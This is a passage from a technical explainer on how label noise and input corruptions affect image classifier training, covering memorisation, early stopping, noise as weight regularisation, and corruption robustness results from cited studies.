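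The second part matters more as the network becomes more confident. The two parts cancel when the network gives the true class a probability of 0.6 and each other class 0.044. At that point it still predicts the right class, but with less confidence than if it had been trained on clean labels.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of this average alone in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They trained a small convolutional network on correctly labelled MNIST digits, but replaced the loss with its average over random labels. Accuracy did not fall as they raised the simulated noise. With actual random labels, the network did better when each training step averaged the gradients of more examples, up to 256. Both results suggest that the harm comes from how individual labels differ from their average.

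### How much noise the true class survives

The true class has the largest entry in the average label as long as η is below (K − 1)/K, where all entries become equal. For ten classes, this threshold is 0.9. At η = 0.8, only one label in five is correct, but the true class still has an entry of 0.2, compared with 0.089 for each other class.

Symmetric noise also preserves the order of the classes when the image itself is ambiguous. If an image belongs to class k with probability P_k, its noisy label is k with probability (1 − λ)P_k + λ/K. Below the limit, 1 − λ is positive, so a class with a higher P_k is also more likely to be the noisy label. A classifier that computed the noisy probabilities exactly would therefore make the same predictions as the best classifier for clean labels, with no need for the value of η.

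In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) use this to prove that, under certain assumptions, a classifier's error rate on correctly labelled test images approaches the lowest achievable rate as the number of training examples goes to infinity. They assume that the training examples are independent draws from one distribution and that the noise is symmetric with η below (K − 1)/K. The classifier must estimate the probability of each noisy label and predict the class with the highest estimate. Its estimates must also be L₁-consistent, meaning that their absolute errors, added up over the classes and averaged over images, shrink to zero as the training set grows.

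L₁-consistency is the demanding assumption. Earlier proofs establish it for some networks with fewer weights than training examples, and for some with more weights than examples if the starting values, step size and number of steps are right. They do not cover every network used in practice. According to Priebe and colleagues, AdaBoost, an older method that combines many simple classifiers, is consistent when training stops at a suitable point, but is highly susceptible to symmetric label noise without a guarantee of consistency. The theorem also does not give the number of examples needed to make the error small. Priebe and colleagues did not enforce consistency in their experiments with convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but accuracy still fell only slowly until η came close to 0.9.

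### Memorising stored labels

The average label describes many draws, but a stored data set contains only one draw per image. Among 1,000 pictures of a 7 at η = 0.4, about 600 carry the label 7 and about 44 carry each other label. All 1,000 pictures update the weights that respond to features common to 7s, and these updates average out to roughly the step the average label would give. But if a weight responds to a peculiarity of one picture, such as a blot beside the stroke, that picture's label influences it in the same way every epoch. If the picture is wrongly labeled 1, the network can learn to predict 1 for images with that blot.

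Memorising the noisy labels lowers the training loss. A network that assigns probability 0.6 to the true class and 0.044 to each other class has an average loss of 1.55 on these labels, the lowest possible for any rule that depends only on the digit. A network that memorises every recorded label can bring the loss close to zero.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained deep networks on images with random labels. The networks reached nearly perfect training accuracy but did poorly on test images with true labels, as Ketha and Ramaswamy recount in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025). This result was a problem for theories that explained good performance on new images by a network's limited capacity, because the same kinds of network had enough capacity to memorise labels with no pattern.

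Ketha and Ramaswamy repeated the test with several network designs and smaller amounts of noise. They redrew a share λ of the labels from all the classes and trained each network until it fitted at least 99% of the recorded labels or had run for 500 epochs. They used neither early stopping nor explicit methods against overfitting, so accuracy is lower than usual for these designs even with clean labels. The table gives accuracy on test images with true labels.

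| Wrong training labels (η) | Fully connected network, MNIST | Convolutional network, Fashion-MNIST | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.9% | 90.7% | 80.0% |
| 18% | 87.4% | 77.7% | 67.4% |
| 36% | 73.3% | 61.4% | 51.5% |
| 54% | 54.2% | 43.3% | 34.5% |
| 72% | 32.1% | 25.6% | 20.0% |
| 90% | 9.8% | 10.1% | not tested |

The fully connected network fitted nearly all its training labels at every noise level, including the last row, where the labels are completely random. Its test accuracy was only a little above the share of correct labels. A program that copied the label of the most similar training digit would do about as well, scoring roughly 1 − η if that digit nearly always belonged to the right class. A convolutional network trained on random CIFAR-10 labels memorised fewer of its labels, fitting only 40% within 500 epochs.

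At η = 0.72, the true label is still far more common than any other, at 28% against 8%, so the theory allows a test accuracy much higher than 32%. Ketha and Ramaswamy report that the fully connected network reached more than 90% earlier in training, even at this noise level.

### Correct labels first, wrong labels later

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains this rise and fall in a model simple enough for proofs. The model has two classes, and every input has two patches. One patch contains a fixed pattern, μ for the first class and −μ for the second. The other contains Gaussian noise that differs from example to example and is unrelated to the class. The researchers flip some labels, fewer than half in each class, and train a two-layer convolutional network by gradient descent.

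Each filter's weights can be written as the sum of a starting value, γ times the class pattern, and, for each training example i, ρ_i times that example's noise patch. A large γ means the network has learned the pattern, while a large ρ_i means it has memorised example i. Apart from small terms, the network's score in favour of example i's recorded label is the average over its filters of γ + ρ_i if the label is correct, and of ρ_i − γ if it is wrong.

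Early in training, all examples have a similar influence on the weights. Correctly labelled examples raise γ and mislabelled ones lower it, so γ grows because most labels are correct. Each ρ_i also grows, but only its own example contributes to it. At the end of this stage, γ is larger than every ρ_i, and the network predicts the true label for every training example, including the mislabelled ones.

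The balance then changes because well-fitted examples push less. Suppose γ is 2 and every ρ_i is 0.5. A correctly labelled example has a score of 2.5, so under the loss used here its push has strength 1/(1 + exp(2.5)), or 0.08. A mislabelled example has a score of −1.5 and a strength of 0.82, nearly eleven times as much. Even if one label in five is wrong, the mislabelled examples push harder in total than the correct ones. The pattern γ stops growing and may shrink, while ρ_i keeps growing for the mislabelled examples until it exceeds γ for a fixed share of them. The network then outputs the false labels for that share.

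Han and colleagues prove that the test error is tiny if training stops at the end of the first stage. If training continues until the loss is close to zero, the test error is at least half the smaller of the two flip rates, or 10% when each class has 20% wrong labels. This second result depends on an unusual test set, in which each input contains a noise patch from the training set with fresh noise added, to imitate backgrounds that recur in real photographs. A memorised patch can therefore mislead the network directly, which would happen less often if the test noise were entirely new. The proofs also require inputs with far more dimensions than there are training examples, and a particular balance between the strengths of the pattern and the noise.

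The same two stages appeared in a deeper network, a VGG trained on CIFAR-10's airplanes and cars with 20% of the labels flipped. The share of mislabelled images that the network classified according to their wrong labels first fell and then rose to 100%. A method that marks the pixels behind a prediction highlighted wings and car outlines at epochs 1 and 41, but highlighted scattered background details at epochs 81 and 121.

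The best time to stop training is at the end of the first stage, but nobody can calculate when that is for a real data set. The usual substitute is to stop when accuracy on held-out images peaks. If the noise is symmetric, the held-out labels need not be clean. A classifier with a true accuracy of a matches noisy labels at a rate of (1 − η)a + (1 − a)η/(K − 1), which rises with a whenever η is below the limit. With ten classes and η = 0.4, a true accuracy of 90% is measured as 54%, and 80% is measured as 49%. The peak stays in the same place, but finding it takes more images because the differences are smaller.

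The two stages also help find wrong labels. At the end of the first stage in the model, every correctly labelled example has a loss of at most log 2, and every mislabelled example has a loss of at least log 2. This value, about 0.69, is the loss of an even guess between two classes. Methods that discard high-loss examples early in training rely on this difference. The separation is less clear with real images, because an unusual picture may have a high loss even if its label is correct.

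### What memorisation changes inside a network

A network that has memorised wrong labels may still contain information about the right classes. Ketha and Ramaswamy tested this with a simple classifier that uses the outputs of one hidden layer and the same noisy labels the network was trained on. For each class, it finds the main directions in which those outputs vary across the training images with that label, and it assigns a new image to the class whose directions fit best. On Fashion-MNIST with 72% wrong labels, this classifier reached about 75% accuracy on test images, compared with 26% for the network itself.

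Ketha and Ramaswamy also applied the method to networks with random, untrained weights, and it usually still beat the memorising network's own predictions, so part of this success does not come from training. In most cases the method did better with trained layers, but not for the fully connected MNIST network with 72% wrong labels. The method's accuracy of more than 80% in that case, compared with the network's 32%, is therefore not evidence that training on the noisy labels had produced useful features.

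Umar, Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, compared layers without using labels, by checking whether images that are close neighbours in one network's layer are also close in another's. In large networks, moderate label noise left the hidden layers almost as informative as clean labels did, but changed the final scores a great deal. This suggests that much of the damage is in the last layer. Training on completely random labels produced layers that were less informative than layers with random weights. When Ketha and Ramaswamy gave their method the true labels, they found the opposite for at least one layer of every network they tested. The two studies used different networks and measures, so it remains unclear how much useful structure survives training on purely random labels.

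*Fisher Rank Inflation*, a preprint by Bathula and Joshi (2026), computed the last layer's gradient separately for thousands of training examples. It then measured the effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which these gradients spread out. The effective rank rose while a ResNet-18 was memorising wrong labels and fell afterwards. It peaked at 29 with clean CIFAR-10 labels, 63 with 20% wrong labels and 97 with 60%. This fits the idea that correct labels pull the weights in shared directions while each false label requires its own direction.

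To find out which examples caused the spread, the researchers removed examples one at a time at the peak. With half the labels wrong, 95% of the 100 examples that contributed most were mislabelled. Correctly labelled images with a high loss contributed almost nothing, so the measure doesn't simply pick out difficult pictures. The effect was weaker in a vision transformer, where 69% of the top 100 were mislabelled.

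### A hundred random labels for every correct one

Rolnick and colleagues found that a network can learn from data in which most labels are wrong. They kept the number of reliably labelled examples fixed and added α randomly labelled examples for each one. The random labels come from all K classes, including the correct one, so λ, the fraction of examples labelled at random, is α/(1 + α). For MNIST with α = 100, λ is 0.99. About 10.9% of the labels for each digit's images are then correct, and each of the nine wrong digits gets about 9.9%.

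A four-layer convolutional network trained on this mixture still classified 91% of clean test digits correctly, compared with about 40% for a network without hidden layers. On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer ResNet reached 85% accuracy when trained with ten random labels for each reliable one. On ImageNet, with five random labels for each reliable one, an 18-layer ResNet included the right class in its top five predictions for 70% of the images.

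To reach 90% on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 reliable labels at α = 10 and about 10,000 at α = 50, or 22,000 and 510,000 training examples in total. A rough calculation explains the increase. With n reliable labels, the true classes have a surplus of n labels over chance. The random labels don't cancel exactly, and the imbalance they leave grows with the square root of the total number of examples, √((1 + α)n). Dividing the surplus by the imbalance gives √(n/(1 + α)), so n must grow in proportion to 1 + α to keep this ratio constant. Going from α = 10 to α = 50 should then raise the requirement from 2,000 to about 9,300, slightly less than the measured 10,000.

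The table of memorising networks shows much heavier damage, partly because its data sets have a fixed size, so each additional wrong label among the 60,000 MNIST digits replaces a correct one. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct labels does more harm than adding random ones, and that clean labels always did better than the same number of noisy ones.

However, data size can't be the whole explanation. If an experimenter redraws 80% of MNIST's labels, 12,000 reliable ones remain and α is only 4, which should be plenty for 90% accuracy by Rolnick and colleagues' figures. Ketha and Ramaswamy's convolutional network scored 28% on such data after fitting 95% of the recorded labels. The fully connected network peaked above 90% at the same noise level, which indicates that prolonged training caused the low final score more than a shortage of correct labels did.

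The experiments with added labels also made memorisation harder. Rolnick and colleagues mostly reused the same images, giving each its correct label once and random labels the other times. No network can fit 101 conflicting labels for one image, so at best it can learn their average. The researchers also ran a check with 2,500 reliable labels and different images for the random ones, and the results were practically the same. But MNIST has only 57,500 other training images, so that check can't have used more than 23 random labels per reliable one. They also chose the best of several learning rates at each noise level, which favours settings that are less affected by the noise.

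The harm from a false label also depends on the picture, and is greatest when the picture resembles the images the network has to classify. When Rolnick and colleagues added CIFAR-100 images with random CIFAR-10 labels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell about half as much as with mislabelled CIFAR-10 images. Adding pictures of random noise with random labels did not noticeably lower accuracy.

### Errors that favour particular classes or images

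Symmetric noise is unusually easy to tolerate because it divides the errors among K − 1 classes. Suppose instead that every wrong label is the next digit, so some 7s are labelled 8 and some 8s are labelled 9. At η = 0.6, a 7 is labelled 7 with probability 0.4 and 8 with probability 0.6, and a network that learns these probabilities correctly will classify it as an 8. Under symmetric noise at the same rate, 7 would still be the most probable label, at 0.4 against 0.067 for each other digit. Priebe and colleagues point out that the limit on the noise rate therefore falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and their convolutional networks came close to it. The half-turned 6s and 9s discussed earlier have the same limit, for the same reason.

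Rolnick and colleagues varied how strongly the errors favoured one class, using MNIST with 20 random labels per reliable one. They shifted the errors towards the digits most easily confused with the true one, towards the least easily confused, or towards digits in random order. In all three cases, accuracy stayed close to its level under symmetric noise until the most common false label was nearly as frequent as the true one. Errors towards confusable digits reduced accuracy slightly less than errors in random order.

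Unequal error rates can do harm even when most labels in every class are correct. Suppose annotators mislabel 40% of class A as B but only 10% of class B as A. An image that belongs to A with probability 0.79 will be labeled A with probability 0.79 × 0.6 + 0.21 × 0.1 = 0.495. A classifier that fits the noisy labels as well as possible will therefore predict B for such images and be wrong 79% of the time, whereas predicting A would be wrong 21% of the time. Priebe and colleagues quote a formula for two classes that gives an error of up to four times the lowest achievable rate in this example. Images that clearly belong to one class are unaffected.

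When labelling errors depend on the image, the overall noise rate doesn't show how much harm they can do. Suppose one in ten 7s has a very short top stroke, and annotators label 60% of these as 1s. Only 6% of all 7s are then mislabelled, far below any limit. But most of the short-stroked 7s have the wrong label, so more data of the same kind will only make the network more confident that they are 1s. Early stopping doesn't help either, because the network can learn the error as a pattern shared by many images, without memorising each wrong label. Neither Priebe and colleagues' theorem nor the two-stage analysis covers such noise.

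Real annotators' mistakes probably combine shared errors like these with isolated slips. Bathula and Joshi repeated their test on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by human annotators, using a set with about 40% wrong labels. Of the 100 images that contributed most to the spread of gradients, 94 were mislabelled, so networks memorise human errors too. But the measure was weak at finding all the errors. It ranked a random mislabelled image above a random correctly labelled one only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

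## Training on mildly corrupted images with correct labels

A grainy or slightly tilted 7 that is still labelled 7 pushes a network towards the right answer for that picture, whereas a wrong label pushes it away. Training on mildly grainy images usually makes a network more accurate on grainy test images, and it may also reduce overfitting, which can raise accuracy on clean images. A short calculation for a linear model explains both effects.

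### Noise as a penalty on the weights

Suppose a model predicts a number y from an image x as w·x, and training minimises the average squared error (w·x − y)². If the training program adds fresh Gaussian noise δ to the image at every step, the squared error becomes

(w·x − y)² + 2(w·x − y)(w·δ) + (w·δ)².

The noise has mean zero and doesn't depend on x or y, so the middle term averages to zero. In the last term, w·δ is a normal number with variance σ²‖w‖². The average loss is therefore

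average of (w·x − y)² + σ²‖w‖².

Training on noisy images is equivalent to training on clean ones with a penalty on large weights, and for a linear model the equivalence is exact at any noise level σ. Statisticians call this penalty ridge regression, and neural network researchers call it weight decay. Random errors in the labels y add only their own variance to the average loss. That amount is the same for all weights w, so label errors don't penalize large weights.

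The penalty also shrinks the initial weights that remain on pixels that are black in every clean training image, because each of these weights now adds σ² times its square to the loss.

Noise shrinks the weights on low-variance features proportionally more than those on high-variance features. If the features are independent and have mean zero, the best weight for each is its clean value times v/(v + σ²), where v is the variance of the feature. With variances of 4 and 1/4 and σ² = 1, the factors are 0.8 and 0.2. The first feature has a standard deviation of 2, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 obscures it only a little. The second has a standard deviation of 0.5 and nearly disappears in the noise. The trained model therefore relies more on high-variance features, even if low-variance ones are just as useful in clean images.

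Suppose y is 0.5 times the first feature plus 0.5 times the second, plus an unpredictable part with variance 4. Noise changes the best weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.4 and 0.1. The table gives the average squared error minus the 4 due to the unpredictable part.

| Training data | Test images | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Noisy | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Unlimited | Clean | 0 | 0.08 |
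| 16 examples | Clean | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Training with noise helps on noisy images and slightly hurts on clean ones when data is unlimited. With 16 examples, it helps on clean images too. Each estimated weight then differs from the true one by a random amount with variance 4/(16v), where v is the variance of the feature. This is 0.06 for the first feature and 1 for the second. Noise helps because it shrinks the weights of low-variance features the most, and these are the least reliable.

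### Bishop's result for networks

A network is not linear, but over short distances its output changes almost linearly. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, uses this to extend the result. If f_k is the network's k-th output and the loss is the squared error, small noise adds the penalty

σ² × average of Σ_k Σ_i (∂f_k/∂x_i)².

The derivative ∂f_k/∂x_i is the rate at which output k changes with pixel i. In a linear model it equals w_i, so the penalty is again σ²‖w‖². For a network, the penalty favours outputs that change slowly in every direction around the training images.

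The full calculation also produces a term with second derivatives, multiplied by the difference between the output and the target. Bishop shows that this term averages to about zero at the minimum of the loss, where the output for an image is close to the average target for such images. Individual errors may still be large, as long as they cancel. This step assumes a large training set and a network flexible enough to represent the average target.

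For cross-entropy, Bishop finds a similar penalty, with each squared derivative divided by f_k(1 − f_k). In a two-class network that turns one score s into a probability p with the logistic function, the penalty is ½σ²p(1 − p)‖∇s‖², where ∇s is the list of the score's derivatives. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the penalty is strongest for images near the boundary. At the same score, a smaller slope puts the image farther from the boundary, and that distance largely determines the error rate under noise.

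The result holds only when the noise is small enough that higher-order terms don't matter. Suppose an output follows sin(kx) as one pixel value x changes, and the target at x = 0 is 0. The formula gives k²σ² as the loss added by noise. At kσ = 0.1 this is 0.0100, and the exact value is 0.0099. At kσ = 2 the formula gives 4, but the exact value is 0.5. Whether σ is small enough therefore depends on how rapidly the network's output varies.

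Recent theory extends this analysis to noise that multiplies pixel values. If each pixel value x_i is multiplied by an independent random number with mean 1 and standard deviation κ, a linear model with weights w_i gains the penalty κ² Σ w_i²x_i², so black pixels contribute nothing. AI-OWLS's *How a little Gaussian dust changes how a network learns* (2026) similarly splits the loss of a two-layer network into the loss of a smoothed network and a penalty that depends on the data. It gives the average output of a unit that replaces negative inputs with 0 as zΦ(z/s) + sφ(z/s), where z is the clean input, s is the standard deviation of the noise that reaches the unit, and Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. At z = 0 this is about 0.4s, the upward shift described earlier for noise at test time. The proof covers only two layers, and its bound is useful only for small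 κ.

### Warps penalise only a few directions

A similar calculation works for small warps. Let x(a) be the image after a rotation by angle a. For small a, x(a) is approximately x + at, where the tangent vector t lists how fast each pixel value changes as the rotation begins. If a is random with mean zero and variance τ², the average loss of a linear model is approximately

average of (w·x − y)² + τ² × average of (w·t)².

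The product w·t is the rate at which the prediction changes as the image starts to rotate. If w is perpendicular to t, the penalty is zero, however large the weights are.

In a row of pixels across a white bar with soft edges, a small shift to the right darkens the left edge and brightens the right edge, so t is −1 at a pixel on the left edge, +1 at one on the right edge and 0 elsewhere. If the weights are 5 at both edge pixels and 0 elsewhere, w·t = 0, so the shift adds no penalty, but noise adds 50σ². If the edge weights are instead 1 and −1, w·t = −2, so the shift adds 4τ² and noise adds 2σ². The shift penalises weights that make the prediction depend on the bar's position, whereas noise penalises all large weights.

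An affine warp has six parameters, so each image has at most six independent tangent directions. Training with small affine warps penalises changes in the output only along these directions, while Gaussian noise penalises changes in all 784 directions of a 28 × 28 image. Training with noise therefore produces general smoothness, while training with warps produces invariance to those particular warps. A linear classifier benefits little from warps because its single set of weights would have to be perpendicular to the tangent vectors of every training image. A deep network avoids this constraint because its derivatives can differ from image to image.

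*Tangent Prop* (Simard, Victorri and colleagues, 1992) added this penalty to the loss directly instead of training on warped copies. Their program rotates an image by a tiny angle, subtracts the original and divides the difference by the angle to obtain the tangent vector t. It then computes how fast the network's outputs change along t and adds the square of that rate to the loss. If the rate is zero for horizontal and vertical shifts, it is also zero for small diagonal ones, because the tangent vector of a combined warp is a sum of the separate tangent vectors.

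Simard and colleagues point out that warped copies are very similar to their originals, so each copy adds little information and learning is slow. On a small artificial problem with one input, their method gave stable results after 1,300 passes through the data, compared with 8,000 for training on altered copies. Each pass also took less computation, so the method was about ten times faster overall.

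The tangent vector describes only the start of a warp, so x + at is not a good approximation of a digit rotated by 15 degrees. Training on fully warped copies avoids this problem, but only for the range of warps in the training set. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, warns that training on rotations of up to 10 degrees may not protect a classifier against larger ones. Training on a wide enough range can help a lot, as it did for Engstrom and colleagues' MNIST network.

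### What Gaussian augmentation improves and what it harms

Ford and colleagues trained networks on images with Gaussian noise and tested them on other kinds of corruption. For each training image, they drew a new standard deviation σ for the noise, between 0 and a maximum of 0.4 for an Inception v3 on ImageNet and 0.1 for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy averaged over five severities. Shot noise is grain whose strength depends on brightness, and impulse noise turns random pixels black or white.

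| Test corruption | ImageNet, clean training | ImageNet, noisy training | CIFAR-10, clean training | CIFAR-10, noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 38.7% | 67.5% | 59.3% | 91.8% |
| Impulse noise | 38.0% | 66.4% | 53.3% | 81.5% |
| Glass blur | 26.4% | 39.4% | 51.1% | 79.6% |
| JPEG compression | 56.2% | 63.6% | 77.2% | 90.0% |
| Defocus blur | 40.3% | 43.4% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| Elastic transformation | 46.8% | 51.6% | 84.8% | 82.2% |
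| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% | 90.4% | 71.5% |
| Lower contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% | 92.2% | 58.9% |

The benefit of training on noise carried over almost completely to other kinds of noise and partly to glass blur and compression. Results on the elastic transformation, which is a warp, went in opposite directions on the two image collections, so smoothness learned from noise doesn't reliably protect against warps. Fog and lower contrast became harder for both networks. At the most severe contrast reduction on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 19.4%. Lower contrast shrinks the differences between pixels, so a network that has learned to ignore small differences may also ignore the object.

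Training with stronger noise can cancel the overall benefit. Average accuracy across CIFAR-10's corruptions was 76.3% after training on clean images, 81.2% after training with noise up to σ = 0.1, and 74.7% with noise up to σ = 0.4.

The effect on clean images resembles the linear example with unlimited data. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, clean test accuracy fell from 75.9% without noise to 74.2% at a noise level of 0.4 and 72.4% at 0.8. The gap between clean training and test accuracy shrank from 15.6 to 13.5 and then 12.2 points. The networks overfitted less, but their accuracy on clean training images fell by more than the gap shrank.

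Gaussian noise doesn't completely prevent overfitting, even when it changes every time an image is loaded. Ford and colleagues trained and tested a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ = 0.15. It classified 99.9% of the training images correctly but only 77.5% of the test images, because it could still recognise individual training images under noise it had not seen before.

### Coarse shapes and fine detail

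Training on noisy images helps classifiers with grain but hurts them with fog. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) look for an explanation in spatial frequencies. Any image can be written as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves describe broad changes in brightness, such as a light sky above dark ground, and high-frequency waves describe fine detail, such as fur.

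Natural images vary most at low frequencies, while Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies. If we treat each wave as a feature in the linear model, the factor v/(v + σ²) is close to 1 for low frequencies and close to 0 for high ones. Training with noise should therefore make a classifier rely more on coarse shapes and less on detail.

Yin and colleagues tested this on trained networks by adding one wave at a time to the test images. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training made them much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest. On images with random noise restricted to very low frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the noise-trained one. Fog and contrast changes act mostly at low frequencies, which fits the losses in the table.

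A classifier also loses useful information when it ignores fine detail. In one experiment, an ImageNet network reached 50% accuracy using only high-frequency detail that people can hardly see. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) says that augmentation with mildly corrupted images lowers clean accuracy because the classifier loses such features.

Frequency alone can't explain everything, however. Yin and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with added random noise that matched the strength of fog at every frequency. This made the network more robust to low-frequency waves but less accurate on fog itself. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the heaviest. The noise matched the typical strength of each wave but not the way the waves combine to form fog, which may be why it didn't help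 with fog.

AutoAugment, a more varied set of image operations chosen automatically for high accuracy on clean images, had fewer drawbacks. It improved robustness to nearly all the CIFAR-10 corruptions and had the best overall result of the six training methods that Yin and colleagues compared.

### How much noise and which kind

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, obtained better results from Gaussian noise by starting from a trained ResNet-50, adding noise to only half of each batch and tuning σ. A single fixed σ worked best. The resulting network did better on ImageNet-C than almost all earlier defences, and the benefit extended to corruptions other than noise. They kept half of each batch clean to preserve accuracy on clean images. This probably helps because a network can usually distinguish grainy images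 from clean ones and can learn to treat them differently.

Geirhos and colleagues found that robustness to one distortion barely transferred to others. Rusak and colleagues later noted that those experiments used far stronger noise than their own. The severity of training noise may therefore affect transfer as much as its type does.

The researchers improved robustness further by training a second, small network to generate noise that causes as many errors as possible. This generator may change the distribution of the noise but has to draw each pixel's noise independently. In each batch, half the images stay clean, 30% receive noise from the current generator and 20% receive noise from earlier versions, so that the classifier stays robust to those too. When they let the generator produce noise that was correlated within small patches, accuracy on images with snow improved.

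The best noise strength is hard to compare across noise types because the same numerical setting can damage images by very different amounts. In *Data Augmentation in Training CNNs*, Akbiyik (2019) matched the strengths of five noise types using structural similarity, a score based on brightness, contrast and structure that equals 1 for identical images. He recommends an average similarity of 0.8, which corresponds to σ = 0.04 for Gaussian noise, as a compromise between robustness and accuracy on clean images. He also prefers speckle noise, which multiplies each pixel's brightness by a random factor, because it gave higher clean accuracy than Gaussian noise in six comparisons and lower in three. This is weak evidence, since nine fair coin tosses give six or more heads about 25% of the time, and the main experiments trained only one network per setting and tested it on 500 images.

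*Navigating Noise* (Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues, 2023) compared a wider range of methods, with 50 tuning trials for each. For image classification, the best were AugMix (which mixes several randomly altered versions of a picture), ordinary crops and flips, and dropout (which switches off random units inside the network). On CIFAR-10, AugMix and the crops and flips each roughly halved the error rate. These two also ranked best on corrupted test images. Gaussian input noise was less dependable, partly because a setting that worked on one image collection often did less well on another.

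By contrast, Ferianc and colleagues found that Gaussian noise on the inputs, weights or internal values was among the best methods for predicting numbers from tables of data. This fits the difference between smoothness and invariance. People know in advance that a flipped or slightly shifted picture of a cat still shows a cat, so they can train an image classifier on those specific alterations. A table of chemical measurements usually has no such known symmetry, so general smoothness is a more reasonable assumption.

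In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) tested how many training images need to be noisy. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with between 0 and 100% of the images corrupted, repeating each experiment ten times. For Gaussian noise with σ between 0.1 and 0.5, corrupting 5% of the training images substantially improved accuracy on noisy test images, and the gains levelled off once about 10% were corrupted. With impulse noise on a fifth of the pixels, accuracy on equally noisy test images rose from about 25% to about 91% once 10 to 20% of the training images were noisy. Accuracy on clean test images stayed between 91% and 92%.

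The older finding that a little matching noise helps a lot therefore still holds for small convolutional networks. But Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues trained and tested with the same kind of noise, so their results don't show whether the benefit transfers to fog or contrast changes. The results also don't show how much noise would help a large pretrained model, which may have learned some robustness from its more varied training images.

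### When augmentation harms particular classes

All these benefits depend on the altered image still showing its class. An operation that removes or changes the class in some images acts like label noise, and it may affect some classes much more often than others.

Suppose a training set has equal numbers of photographs labelled "keyboard" and "desktop computer". One in ten keyboard photographs is a close-up on a desk, and no uncropped computer photograph looks like that. If random cropping turns 15% of the computer images into similar close-ups and leaves the keyboard images unchanged, 0.15/0.25 = 60% of the close-ups will be labelled "desktop computer". A classifier that fits these labels as well as possible will classify all these close-ups as computers, and its accuracy on keyboards will fall by 10 points. With 1,000 equally common classes, this would lower average accuracy by only 0.01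 points, which hardly anyone would notice.

As with the short-stroked 7s that annotators label as 1s, more images of the same kind wouldn't help.

According to *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023), Balestriero and colleagues found in 2022 that crops and random colour changes can make ImageNet classifiers favour some classes over others. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) measures this problem as the range of accuracies across classes, with and without augmentation. A wider range is a useful warning, but the range depends only on the best and worst classes, so it can miss a drop in accuracy for a class between them.

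Training on images with Gaussian noise can also make a classifier favour one class, even when the noise doesn't hide the object in most images. In the earlier example with two normally distributed classes, suppose 90% of the images belong to A. The best classifier for clean images gets 99.5% of A and 93% of B right. If all the training images have noise at σ = 1, the best boundary for them is closer to B. On clean images, a classifier with that boundary gets 99.9% of A but only 82% of B right. Its accuracy on B is 11 points lower, but overall accuracy falls by less than one point because only 10% of the images belong to B.

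### Weaker labels for stronger crops

One remedy is to use milder crops for the affected classes, but this requires identifying them. Soft augmentation, a 2023 method, instead lowers the weight of the recorded label as the alteration gets stronger. A mildly cropped image keeps a weight of 1 on its recorded class, while a severely cropped one might have a weight of 0.6, with the remaining 0.4 divided among the other classes. Unlike ordinary label smoothing, this leaves the labels of clean images unchanged.

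In the keyboard example, the close-ups from computer photographs come only from severe crops, while those from keyboard photographs need little or no cropping. If severe crops have a weight of 0.6 and the other images a weight of 1, the close-ups labeled "keyboard" have a total weight of 0.10 × 1 = 0.10, and those labeled "computer" have 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09. The best answer for a close-up is then "keyboard" again, with a probability of about 0.40, against 0.36 for "computer".

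Weakening labels according to crop strength works only as well as crop strength predicts the loss of the object. A severe crop that still shows a dog's whole head has its label weakened unnecessarily, while a mild crop that cuts off a small bird at the edge keeps its full label. Spreading the remaining weight evenly over the other classes is also only approximate, since a picture whose computer has been cropped out is much more likely to show a keyboard than a polar bear. A label based on P(y = k | x̃) would reflect both how recognizable the object still is and which other classes are likely, but estimating that probability for a cropped photograph requires a good classifier or a human judge.

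## Training on images corrupted almost beyond recognition

Under mild noise, the class of every training image is still visible. In a 2026 paper first titled *Learning from almost nothing*, Tahmassebpur and colleagues examine what a network can learn when noise destroys almost all of each image but every label is correct. Noise this strong is far outside the range where Bishop's approximation holds, so the penalty on steep outputs can't explain the results.

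### Accuracy when most pixels are random

The main experiments use replacement noise, which turns each pixel into a random number with probability p. At p = 0.8, about 157 of an image's 784 pixels keep their values, and nothing marks which ones. The researchers used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST, which contains handwritten Japanese characters in the same format. They trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 128 units each for 20 epochs. For each value of p, they made 100 noisy versions of the training set, trained a network on each and tested it on clean images.

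At p = 0.75, accuracy was 80 to 90% on MNIST and 70 to 80% on the other two sets. At p = 0.8, it was still about 70% or higher on all three, and it did not fall to the 10% expected from guessing until p was close to 1. Tahmassebpur and colleagues say the training images at p = 0.75 are extremely difficult for a person to recognise, but they report no test with human observers.

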